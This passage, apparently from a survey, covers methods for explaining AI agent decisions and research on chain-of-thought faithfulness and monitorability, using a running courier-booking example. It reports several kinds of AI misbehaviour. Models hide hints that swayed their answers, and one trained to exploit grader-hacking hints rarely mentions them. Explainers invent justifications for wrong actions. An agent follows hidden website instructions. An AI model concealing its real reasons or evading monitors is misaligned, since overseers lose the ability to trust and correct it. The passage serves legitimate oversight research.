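In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used observations of an agent in many situations to build a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree is a model that reaches a choice through a series of simple tests. To explain one action, a program follows the tree from the top to the final choice and writes down the tests along the way. It then gives a language model this path, a description of the task, some examples and the action to explain.

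The method was tested on a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic heals victims. In one example, the explanation is that the medic moved east to get closer to an unexplored room, which suggests it was prioritizing exploration. When the user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in another room, the language model replies that the decision path contains no test for that victim. Either the medic did not observe the victim or it did not use the information, which could be a flaw in how it decides.

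A follow-up paper, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), improved how the tree is trained. One small mistake by the tree can lead to situations missing from its training examples, where it can make more mistakes. The new method also collects examples from the situations the tree itself leads to, so mistakes are less likely to build up.

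The path matters most when a language model would otherwise guess. In some situations, an agent that explores every room before rescuing anyone makes the same next move as an agent that rescues victims as it finds them. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue victims right away. For agents that explored first, explanations with the path identified the strategy in 90% of these ambiguous cases. Explanations without it never did, whether GPT-4 had only the situation and the move or also had examples of the agent's behavior. Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, but the gap is very large. Even with the path, the explanations identified the agent's specific goal in only 35% of the same cases.

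The explanations also helped people predict an agent's next move. Twenty-nine university students made predictions before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with the tree-based explanations than with none, and about 18 times higher than with the same path in a fixed template. Students did about as well with the tree-based explanations as with those by a human expert. So the path is not very helpful to people until the language model has put it into ordinary language.

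But this also allows the language model to add false statements. Zhang and colleagues found fewer false statements when the model used the path, but some remained, and participants could not reliably spot them. Some participants knew that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the better one, because it might have fitted another agent. Relying on users to catch the module's mistakes is therefore a poor safeguard.

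For the courier agent, a builder would log many bookings and fit a tree to them. The tree might contain the test "Is FedEx first in the list?", and the user might read that the agent usually books whichever courier comes first. Of the designs considered here, only this one could reveal the list-order habit without relying on the agent's program or its stated reasons. It works only if the builder logged the order and the order varied. If FedEx was always first, the tree cannot distinguish a preference for FedEx from a habit of picking the first courier. If nobody logged the order, the tree might test for urgency instead, because FedEx happened to be first in the lists for urgent documents.

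The tree needs structured inputs, such as "urgent: yes" or "price limit: none". It does not work directly on images, and someone would have to convert a free-form email into these fields first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not show how the agent decides, but argue that they can be useful if they capture its general behavior. The tree can run before the agent acts because the builder fits it in advance and it needs only the current situation and the proposed choice.

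Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, applies a similar idea to an agent's overall behavior. A program turns records of many runs into structured text, which a language model summarizes in stages. Because the model's summaries vary, the program combines several into one. Before delegating anything to the courier agent, a user could learn from such a summary that it tends to ignore prices, but the summary would not show whether price played a role in today's booking. Admoni also warns that more abstract and fluent explanations are harder to check against the agent's behavior.

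### Reasons written before the action

An agent built on a language model can supply its own explanation. Datta and colleagues note that many recent models put special markers around their reasoning, so a program can separate it from the final answer. The simplest explanation module shows the user everything between the markers and waits for approval. Other modules shorten the reasoning, as in a reasoning summary or the reports of Vineis and colleagues.

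In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short explanation in a fixed format before each action. They tested this on poker, where players act without seeing one another's cards. At each turn, the prompt gives the model its cards, the size of the pot, the legal actions, its opponents' recent moves and a profile of each opponent. The model must first write one or two sentences of explanation. It then states how strong its hand is, its risk tolerance, its goal and which opponent's profile influenced it. Finally, it writes its action in a form that a program can read, and the game executes it.

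For the booking, the narrative might be: "The document is urgent and there is no budget, so I'll use the fastest courier." The record could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Book FedEx |
| Price | $150 |
| Price limit | None |
| Deadline | 9:00 a.m. |
| Goal | Fastest delivery |

The record is easier to check than the narrative. A user can see at a glance that the agent found no price limit. A program can compare the price with the quotes and the deadline with FedEx's promised delivery time, which would have caught the 10:00 delivery time in Desai and Riedl's original example. But these checks would not reveal that the agent chose FedEx because it was first in the list, unless the agent recorded that reason.

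The declared action can also differ from the one carried out. The poker program changes illegal moves into legal ones. If the model tries to raise when it can't, for example, the program makes it call (match the current bet) instead. The explanation for the raise then accompanies the call. As with the missing FedEx pickup, the module should request a new explanation whenever the action changes.

### What the poker agents said, believed and did

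Wang and colleagues tested six language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models played against one another and against simple programs with fixed styles, such as a "maniac" that bets aggressively whatever its cards. The researchers then used a program to check 2,427 decisions for contradictions and missing statements, and used language models to audit each decision by reading the explanation, the game situation and the action.

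The auditors judged 43% of the explanations to be rationalized, meaning they contradicted the facts or the action, gave implausible reasons or left out something relevant. The program flagged 21%. The auditors' rate was 31% before the shared cards appeared, rose to 61% once the first three were on the table, and was 64 to 65% in the last two rounds. It was 77% for high-risk actions and 38% for the rest. Across models, it ranged from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini.

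These figures show that an explanation written before the action can still fit it badly, but not how often the stated reason was not the real cause. If a model bet because it misjudged a weak hand as strong, and its explanation said so, the auditors would still mark it down. If the explanation omitted the strength of the hand, the auditing instructions required a low score for that item, even if the rest was accurate. Yet a plausible but invented reason could pass. What Wang and colleagues call faithfulness is therefore mostly consistency between the explanation, the action and the cards.

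The auditors were also less reliable in the later rounds, where they found more problems. Individual auditors' scores correlated only moderately with a rule-based standard (0.29 to 0.39), and less so after the shared cards appeared. So part of the jump from 31% to 61% may reflect the difficulty of auditing a complicated hand. Wang and colleagues trust the auditors' yes-or-no judgments and rankings more than their exact scores.

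The models also kept numerical beliefs about each opponent, such as how aggressive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. They tended to agree about aggressiveness, which is easy to see from bets, but less about an opponent's tolerance for risk. To test whether the beliefs affected play, the researchers changed one number and left the rest of the prompt alone. They replaced a belief p with

p′ = σ(logit(p) ± 2.5),

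where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ is its inverse. This is a large change. It turns a belief of 0.5 into about 0.92 or 0.08.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the beliefs influenced the models' decisions because about 89% of the changes were consistent with the expected direction, but their more detailed results give little support for this. The models chose a different action 15 to 32% of the time after the researchers edited beliefs about opponents' aggressiveness, and 15 to 29% of the time when they reran the same decision without an edit. For Qwen3-32B, making opponents look more aggressive increased raises by about 4 percentage points, but making them look less aggressive had nearly the same effect. The experiment cannot rule out that beliefs matter, but most of the changes look like ordinary randomness.

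Because choices can vary randomly between runs, a second run asked to explain why a courier agent chose FedEx might itself have chosen UPS. Its explanation could be accurate about its own choice and still not apply to the booking. TriEx avoids this by taking the explanation and the action from the same response.

### One line of reasoning, two outputs

In TriEx, the model writes the explanation first, so it can use the explanation when it chooses the action. A model that chooses first and explains afterward can write whatever makes the choice look good. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) proposes a third arrangement, in which the model reasons first and then uses that reasoning to write the answer and the explanation separately, so neither can draw on the other.

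P, C and A again stand for prompt, chain of thought and answer, and E stands for the explanation. Explanation modules usually generate E from P, C and A. The method of Cahlik and colleagues generates A and E separately, each from only P and C, so the explanation cannot be adjusted to fit an answer that departed from the reasoning.

Cahlik and colleagues found that answers and explanations agreed closely in several problem domains. The models often copied partial decisions from the reasoning into both. The reasoning could also improve the answers.

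In the courier case, the chain of thought might end with "book FedEx, because it is urgent". The answer would copy the courier, and the explanation would copy the courier and the reason. The two would match even if FedEx had entered the reasoning because of its position in the list. A mismatch would be more informative to the user. If the explanation gave reasons for UPS while the agent was about to book FedEx, either the reasoning had not reached a clear choice or one of the outputs did not follow it. A program could detect the mismatch and hold the booking.

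### Guarantees and trust

A builder has to decide which of these weaknesses matters most for the task. The table compares what each design ensures, what the user has to take on trust, and whether the design would reveal the list-order habit.

| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Left to trust | Would list order show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules compared with alternatives | The explanation cites the agent's actual rules and compares the options correctly, if the world is predictable | That the agent found the best plan for its rules | No, but the tie would |
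| Record of selected plans | The goals and beliefs were in the agent's record when it chose | That the record includes what decided between possible plans | Only if it counts as a preference, and then in disguise |
| Translation into human speech | Nothing about the agent's reasons | That the sentence fits the situation, and any reason it gives | No |
| Decision tree and language model | The path comes from a model fitted to the agent's behavior | That the tree matches the agent here and that the language model adds nothing false | Yes, if the order varied and someone logged it |
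| Narrative and record before the action | The explanation precedes the action and comes from the same response | That the stated reasons decided the action | Only if the model writes it |
| Separate answer and explanation | The explanation was not written to fit the answer | That the reasoning contains the real reason | Only if the reasoning mentions it |

Symbolic agents offer the strongest guarantees, but a symbolic courier agent would handle requests in everyday language poorly. A builder could instead have a language model read the request and fill in the deadline, the price limit and anything else that matters. A short program would then choose the cheapest courier that meets these requirements, and a template would explain the choice. The language model could still misread "urgent", but the user would see its interpretation in a field and could correct it. The order of the courier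 list would affect the choice only if two prices were equal.

This works because choosing a courier depends on only a few fields and a simple rule. For tasks like rewriting a contract or fixing a program, nobody can write down the rule in advance, so the user has to rely on what the model writes about its own decision.

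## Comparisons of the explanation with the trace behind it

Someone who has both the trace and the explanation can check whether the explanation left out, added or changed anything. This tests only how accurately the explanation translates the trace, not whether the trace gives the agent's real reason. For many of the most capable models, outsiders can't do even this check because the companies that develop them don't share the full traces.

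### What a trace can contain

The courier agent's trace might look like this:

> The user says it's urgent and gave no budget, so cost shouldn't matter. FedEx quotes $150 for delivery before 10:00. UPS is $100, but I haven't checked whether it's too late for today's pickup. It's not worth the risk. The document is Dana's severance agreement and she's in the office from 9. I'm booking FedEx with the saved card.

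A user could correct several things in this trace. The agent read "urgent" as "at any price". Its evidence for FedEx is a quote that misses the 9:00 deadline. It rejected UPS while acknowledging that it hadn't checked whether UPS could do the job. The message "FedEx, because it is urgent and there is no price limit" is accurate to the trace but leaves out the unchecked guess about UPS, which a user could have settled with one phone call.

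The trace also includes the fact that Dana is losing her job. The user presumably knows this, but a colleague who approves payments or someone who reads the logs later may not, so the explanation should leave it out. A module that omits something from the trace therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the right content depends on who will read the explanation.

Real traces are longer and less orderly. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sentences in a chain of thought by function: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, dealing with uncertainty, combining results, checking earlier steps or stating the answer. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes a similar mix, in which the model restates the request, tries approaches and abandons some of them. A module therefore can't just copy the last few sentences, because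 the model often interprets the instruction near the start and may reverse a conclusion before the end. When Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a trace with errors in it, several couldn't connect its conclusions to their premises.

### Who shows the trace

The table lists what developers can get from seven companies. The first four rows are based on current documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (*Gemini thinking*) and DeepSeek (*Thinking Mode*). The other three come from a March 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues.

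| Company | Reasoning available to developers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary, on request |
| Anthropic | Summary, off by default on recent models |
| Google | Summary, on request |
| DeepSeek | Full chain of thought |
| Qwen | Full chain of thought |
| Mistral | Full chain of thought |
| xAI | None, though its app shows users a summary |

The survey also lists Anthropic as giving developers the raw reasoning of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's current guide, no setting returns raw reasoning. An older guide, Anthropic's *extended thinking*, indicates that summaries arrived with the Claude 4 models, so the survey's entry was probably wrong from the start. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, people who host gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, can return its raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer.

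The companies explain their choice briefly. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives the reason as "for safety", and Anthropic's guide gives "preventing misuse". Another reason is to protect against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's reasoning. OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue, and it discards the encrypted text if the conversation moves to another model family or organization. Its guide calls this one of its safeguards against distillation. According to Chen and colleagues, summaries are also meant to spare readers too much information and to limit leaks of sensitive content.

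Concerns about misuse and copying explain why a developer can't have the original trace as well as a summary. They are hard to reconcile with an outside check, since an auditor needs the same text that a competitor would want. Readability is a good reason to offer a summary, but it doesn't explain withholding the trace. Privacy doesn't fully explain it either when the private data belongs to the user who is asking.

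With DeepSeek's models, a builder can write an explanation module that reads the full trace, and can test the module's explanations against it. With Claude or GPT models, the module starts from a summary of the trace, so its explanation is a summary of that summary. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply may not help, because several of Anthropic's recent models might refuse.

### Summaries and progress notes

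*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that the full reasoning was more detailed than the summaries the companies display.

A summary of the courier trace above might include the courier, the price and one reason but leave out the guess about UPS. The user would not know that anything of interest was missing.

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them, so it can't correct mistakes. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, a model asked for the capital of France answers in one sentence. The 74-word summary of its reasoning, written in the first person, includes the idea that it might be nice to add "just a hint of that charm" Paris is known for. A reader can't tell whether the model considered this or the summarizer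 added it.

Some recent models also write short notes for the person watching them work, which come closer to an explanation before action. Anthropic calls them progress updates. Each one comes immediately before a tool call and covers what the model has just found and what it is about to do. In the guide's example, a model is fixing a login test that fails after an hour. It writes that the code never refreshes an expired token and that it is now editing a file to add the refresh. The user could object to either the finding or the intended action.

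The developer receives a summary of the note, usually a sentence or two, rather than the note itself. The model can skip a note, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where a user might need them most. A note also doesn't stop the agent from acting. If the tool runs in the developer's own program, that program can hold the call until the user agrees, but the developer has to build that step.

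OpenAI's guide describes similar "preambles" before tool calls. In its sample, the user reads that the model will inspect some logs and then summarize the cause of a problem and the remedy. The sample gives a plan but no reason for it, like the FedEx confirmation, which doesn't explain the price.

Summaries have also sometimes been missing just before a model acts. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company acknowledged that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes returned no summary, particularly when a request included tools. One developer had noticed that summaries usually appeared before text replies but often not directly before a tool call. OpenAI said it had improved summaries for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3.

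### From trace to report to narrative

Vineis and colleagues had full traces to work with, so they could measure how much an explanation loses on the way from the trace to the reader. Their module works in five steps:

1. A program puts the trace into a standard form. It separates what the agent wrote from what came back from its tools.
2. A language model splits the user's request into requirements that someone could check one by one.
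3. At each step of the trace, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled and what evidence there is for each. Every proposal has to point to a specific place in the trace, and a program throws out those whose pointers don't hold up.
4. The program compares the agent's behavior with the evidence and gives each requirement a label.
5. A language model turns the resulting report into a narrative. It works from the report alone, without the original trace.

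The labels depend on three yes-or-no values for each requirement r at step t. The first, β, is whether the agent behaves as if r were settled. The second, ε_int, is whether the agent's own text supports r, and the third, ε_ext, is whether outside evidence, such as a search result, supports it. Four of the eight possible combinations count as mismatches between behavior and evidence, for example when the agent treats a requirement as settled without evidence or keeps searching when it already has the answer.

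Suppose the requirement is that the document arrives by 9:00 and the agent goes ahead and books FedEx, so β is 1. The label then depends on the evidence:

| Agent's own text | FedEx's quote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "FedEx will make the deadline" | By 8:30 | Fully grounded |
| "FedEx will make the deadline" | Before 10:00 | Self grounded |
| Nothing about the time | By 8:30 | Externally grounded |
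| Nothing about the time | Before 10:00 | Ungrounded |

Only the last row is a mismatch. In the second row, the agent asserts that FedEx will be on time, and the method counts this as evidence. That may be reasonable for a calculation the agent did itself, but an agent can't know a delivery time without looking it up. A builder who adapted the method for purchases should make "self grounded" a warning for facts the agent would have to look up.

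Vineis and colleagues tested the module on agents that use tools to answer questions from the benchmarks GAIA, which sets tasks for general AI assistants, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. One agent alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and another followed a loop of planning, acting and reflecting. For the third agent, they used existing public traces that consist mostly of reasoning. This gave 548 traces. Every explanation method used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

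The module's best scores were those given earlier, for the agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It scored 0.842 on the planning agent and 0.644 on the public traces. Across all 32 traces with a human reference, its reports recovered 0.816 of the content on average. When the same model filled in the whole report from a single prompt, the average was 0.061. Under the strict scoring, 74% of the single-prompt reports got zero. Those reports weren't necessarily nonsense. Filling in such an elaborate form in one go is difficult, and a larger model might do better.

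Comparing the narratives is fairer, because people judged them as explanations and not as completed forms. Vineis and colleagues compared the module's narratives with ones the model wrote directly from the trace. For the 26 traces that had both kinds, evaluators rated the module's narrative as more faithful to the trace 20 times and equally faithful six times. Overall, they approved of 97% of the module's narratives and 31% of the direct ones.

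Evaluators agreed that 73% of the direct narratives contained the essential information, but gave 46% the lowest rating for faithfulness to the trace. A user who sees only the narrative would notice that the information is there, but not that the narrative departs from the trace. The module never failed, but the direct method produced nothing usable for 99 of the 548 traces, even after up to 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for the model.

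The researchers also gave the poor single-prompt reports to the same narrator. Evaluators found 90% of those narratives true to the report they came from but only 48% of them complete, compared with 94% of the narratives based on the module's own reports. The narrator had passed on the faults of its source. A module that works from a provider's summary also passes on the summary's faults, and comparing its explanation with the summary wouldn't reveal them.

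Automatic checking worked only when the language model had a good reference for comparison. When asked to judge overall quality, the model approved 83% of the direct narratives in one set, while people approved 22%. When it compared narratives with the module's structured report, it caught 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the trace, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. That many false alarms might be tolerable before a large payment but would be a nuisance before every tool call.

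The method is post hoc because it relies on the agent's next action, but much of it could run before the agent acts. The list of requirements comes from the user's request alone, and the evidence comes from steps the agent has already taken. If the agent paused with a proposed booking, the module could use the booking as the next action, assign the labels and write the narrative for that step. Only the summary of the whole run has to wait until the run ends. Nobody has tested this version, and question answering involves few actions that a user would want to stop.

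The list of requirements might be worth showing to the user even earlier. It is an interpretation of the request separate from the agent's, and a user who saw no price limit in it could add one before the agent contacted any couriers.

### An explainer that defends wrong actions

Vineis and colleagues kept their narrator from adding much by restricting what it could refer to. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a less restricted setup, in which a language model explains each step of an agent that manages an electricity grid.

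The agent tracks hourly demand in Germany and raises or lowers generation. It updates its estimate of demand and the uncertainty of that estimate with every new reading, and picks its action by scoring the options. At each step, the explainer received the previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the forecast for the next hour, the gap between the forecast and the agent's expectation, and the action as "increase", "decrease" or "hold".

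The explainer did not receive the uncertainty, the size of the change or the scores. The scores determined the action, so without them the explainer had no access to the agent's reason for choosing it. Like the *Frogger* translators, it could only write an explanation that suited the situation, though it had enough numbers to detect when an action looked odd.

To test this, Raval and colleagues picked cases where the agent had acted wrongly, which they defined as moving generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand even though it had given a higher score to an option in the right direction. They don't explain why an agent that picks by score would pass over the higher-scoring option. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The explanations presented the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following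 the forecast.

In one example, the latest demand was 49,840 megawatts (MW), the forecast for the next hour was 50,210 MW, and the agent chose to decrease generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent did this to avoid overproduction because it anticipated "a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". The prompt didn't give current generation, and the forecast was 370 MW above the latest demand. Raval and colleagues write that the explainers got the numbers and the direction of the forecast right and failed only to evaluate the action. This example looks more like a mistranslation of the forecast, which a program could have caught by comparing the two numbers.

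The prompt made such answers likely. In it, the researchers cast the model as an expert analyst and told it to "explain why the agent chose" the action in one sentence, which presupposes that there was a good reason. They also told it to focus on the practical implications, "not the math", although the math showed that the action was wrong. For these cases, they added that the agent had chosen the action deliberately. They defend the prompt as typical of real deployments but treat their rates as upper bounds, since they didn't try a neutral question such as whether the action was consistent with the data.

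The rates are uncertain for other reasons too. All the cases come from about eight days of data, the researchers have no record of exactly how they selected them, and they defined a wrong action only after the experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are also old models, so 80 to 95% can't be taken as the rate for explainers in general. Still, the result shows that when a prompt asks for a justification, a fluent one is little evidence that the action was sensible.

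A second experiment shows that an explanation can accurately translate the agent's trace and still miss a false reading in it. The researchers added 600 MW to ten readings in a row, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 MW. None of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned that the readings might be wrong. When the agent received a reading of 52,780 MW instead of the true 52,180, GPT-4o described the resulting increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand, which matched the agent's false record. However, the models received only one step at a time and had no second source to check the readings against. The error was also not much larger than the agent's usual error of about 400 MW, so a simple statistical alarm might have missed it.

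Raval and colleagues suggest asking the explainer whether the data justifies the action, or how the action compares with the next-best option, but they tested neither. For the courier agent, the module's prompt would change from "Explain why the agent chose FedEx" to "Does the record support booking FedEx over UPS?" With the trace above, a good answer would mention the 10:00 delivery time and the pickup that the agent never checked. A builder would also have to try the new prompt on sensible bookings, because people soon learn to click past a module that objects to everything.

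## Tests of whether traces mention what moved the decision

If a trace omits something that influenced the decision, such as the position of FedEx in the courier agent's list, even a perfect translation of the trace will omit it. Researchers can test for such omissions without looking inside the model. They add a cue to the prompt, keep the cases where the cue changes the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the cue.

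### Counting mentions

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Researchers then ask all 100 again with an extra line, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C". The line always names an option that the model didn't pick the first time. In this made-up example, the second round goes as follows:

| What the model does after the cue | Questions |
|---|---|
| Keeps its first answer | 65 |
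| Switches to the suggested option and mentions the cue | 12 |
| Switches to the suggested option without mentioning the cue | 18 |
| Switches to one of the other two options | 5 |

The model switched to the suggested option 30 times and mentioned the cue in 12 of those cases, so its mention rate is 40%. The 65 unchanged answers don't count because the cue had no visible effect on them.

Models also change their answers by chance. The last row shows five switches to the two options that nobody suggested, so two or three switches to the suggested option would probably have happened without the cue. If 2.5 of the unmentioned switches were accidental, excluding them raises the rate from 40% to about 44% (12/27.5). The small sample matters more, since the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 30 is about 25% to 58%.

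A higher rate isn't always better for the user. Suppose a second model switches to the suggested option only five times and mentions the cue in one of those cases. Its rate is 20%, half that of the first model, but it changed only four answers without mentioning the cue, while the first model changed 18.

A builder could test the courier agent by replaying old requests with the couriers listed in a different order. If the agent keeps booking whichever courier comes first while citing urgency in its reasoning, the order is affecting its choice, and any explanation based on that reasoning will leave this out.

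### How often models mention the cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their cues included answers suggested by a supposed expert and example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. These cues changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a larger test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of cue:

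- Sycophancy: the prompt gives someone's opinion about the answer.
- Consistency: the prompt presents an answer as the model's own earlier one.
- Visual pattern: a mark singles out an option.
- Metadata: data attached to the question contains an answer.
- Grader hacking: the prompt includes the code that will grade the answer.
- Unethical information: the prompt offers an answer that someone got without permission.

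When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they leveled off. A model trained to exploit the hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old, and two models can't show whether the problem is general. Young therefore tried the same six kinds of cue on 12 models that anyone can download, from nine model families. The questions were 300 from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 41,832 runs correspond to each model answering each question once without a cue and once with each of the six. The cues influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a cue.

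The rate at which traces mentioned what moved the decision ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Low rates are not inevitable, and a builder can't assume one model's rate applies to another. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

Mention rates were lowest for consistency (35.5%) and sycophancy (53.9%), although Young had expected them to be lowest for metadata and grader hacking. The low rates are a problem for explanations to users, because an agent constantly sees its own earlier statements and its user's opinions but rarely sees leaked grading code.

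Deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges a cue is partly a judgment. For example, a model might write "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out", then reach C by weak reasoning. The trace mentions the cue, but not as a reason for the answer. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to dismiss.

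A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can repeat a hint without admitting that it followed it. Young takes this gap as a sign that models recognize a cue's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation could be that answers are short and omit most things. Either way, a module that reads only the agent's final message will probably miss much of what the reasoning contains.

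Whether a trace mentions an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a helpful hint agrees with the rest of the reasoning and gives the model nothing to discuss. Similarly, a courier agent might comment on a suspicious quote but never mention the list order that determined its choice.

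### What an omission proves

If a cue reliably changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of the decision. In the phonograph case, the missing factor could be the commission.

However, omitting a cue from the trace doesn't show that the rest of the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a cue can influence the answer by influencing that reasoning. Also, a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which the cue supplies, so the model can take this shortcut even if it would need written reasoning for a harder task. A low rate of mentioning cues on such questions therefore doesn't establish that an agent could plan a complicated delivery while writing about something else.

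### Reasoning a model cannot do without

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons a chain of thought might be informative. The model may be unable to complete the task without writing out some of its reasoning (*necessity*), or it may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to (*propensity*). Tests with cues usually involve simple questions and don't separate the two reasons.

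The necessity argument depends on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, computes. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result. That text enters at the first layer when the model computes the next token, so it serves as working memory.

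Korbak and colleagues derive the "externalized reasoning property" from this. It holds that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand that text by default. Only the first claim follows from the transformer's design. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, but it tends to use words as people do because it learns from human writing.

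Korbak and colleagues also report that models often reveal their reasons in practice. For example, when a website contains hidden instructions for an agent, the agent may write, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A user who read this before the transfer would know to stop it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this openness comes from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much from a tendency to do so even when they don't need to.

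Choosing among three couriers probably requires no written reasoning, so the user would be relying on the agent's propensity to write its reasoning down anyway. Planning 40 shipments through several depots under one budget would require the agent to keep running totals somewhere. But those totals could be correct and easy to follow even if the text never mentioned a preference for FedEx that affected the plan. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that necessity ensures that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but not all the relevant reasoning.

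*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied the training that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, and found that harder test questions consistently came with lower monitorability. This is compatible with the necessity argument, since a text can contain steps the model needs and still be too difficult or incomplete for an observer to follow. But builders can't assume that a harder decision will come with a more informative explanation.

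*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also reports that monitorability was often higher when the model attended less to the reasoning text while producing its answer. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words, is only a rough guide to what influences the output. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an informative text as proof that the model relied on it.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

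Counting mentions tests only one way a trace can be informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers change the prompt, and a monitor, usually another language model, has to find evidence of the change in the chain of thought. In a *process* evaluation, experts list the ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In an *outcome-property* evaluation, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

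The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. Suppose a courier's position in the list affected 50 of an agent's 100 bookings. If the monitor detects 40 of those and clears 45 of the other 50, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every booking scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags bookings by coin flip scores about 0.25.

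This test takes false alarms into account, which a count of mentions does not. An agent that listed every detail of its prompt as a possible influence would mention every cue, but its reasoning wouldn't help the monitor or a user tell which bookings depended on list order.

Chance variation is a problem for intervention evaluations, as it was with the 100 questions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a method for filtering out cases where chance variation dominates the effect of the intervention.

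In the 2025 results, most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy. Young's low rates for sycophancy are consistent with this result.

Monitorability also improved when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI tested this by varying how much reasoning a model does. Anthropic's 2025 study made a different comparison, between chains of thought that mentioned a cue and ones that omitted it, and found that those that omitted it were longer. A builder might therefore get better explanations by allowing more reasoning, but the length of a particular explanation isn't a reason to trust it more.

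A smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in this comparison only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

OpenAI also tried asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had originally reasoned little. The new chain of thought helped the monitor more than the new answer did. Before a booking, a module could ask the courier agent whether the order of the list affected its choice, but the builder would have to suspect list order first. If the provider returned only summaries, the module would also see less of the chain of thought.

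### A step backward with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated these measurements on Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. The difference was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra scored lower in almost every test environment.

Most of the decline came from brevity. Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and it more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared in several environments, at least for longer chains. If the trace is empty, an explanation module can only construct a rationale from the situation and the action, as the *Frogger* translators did.

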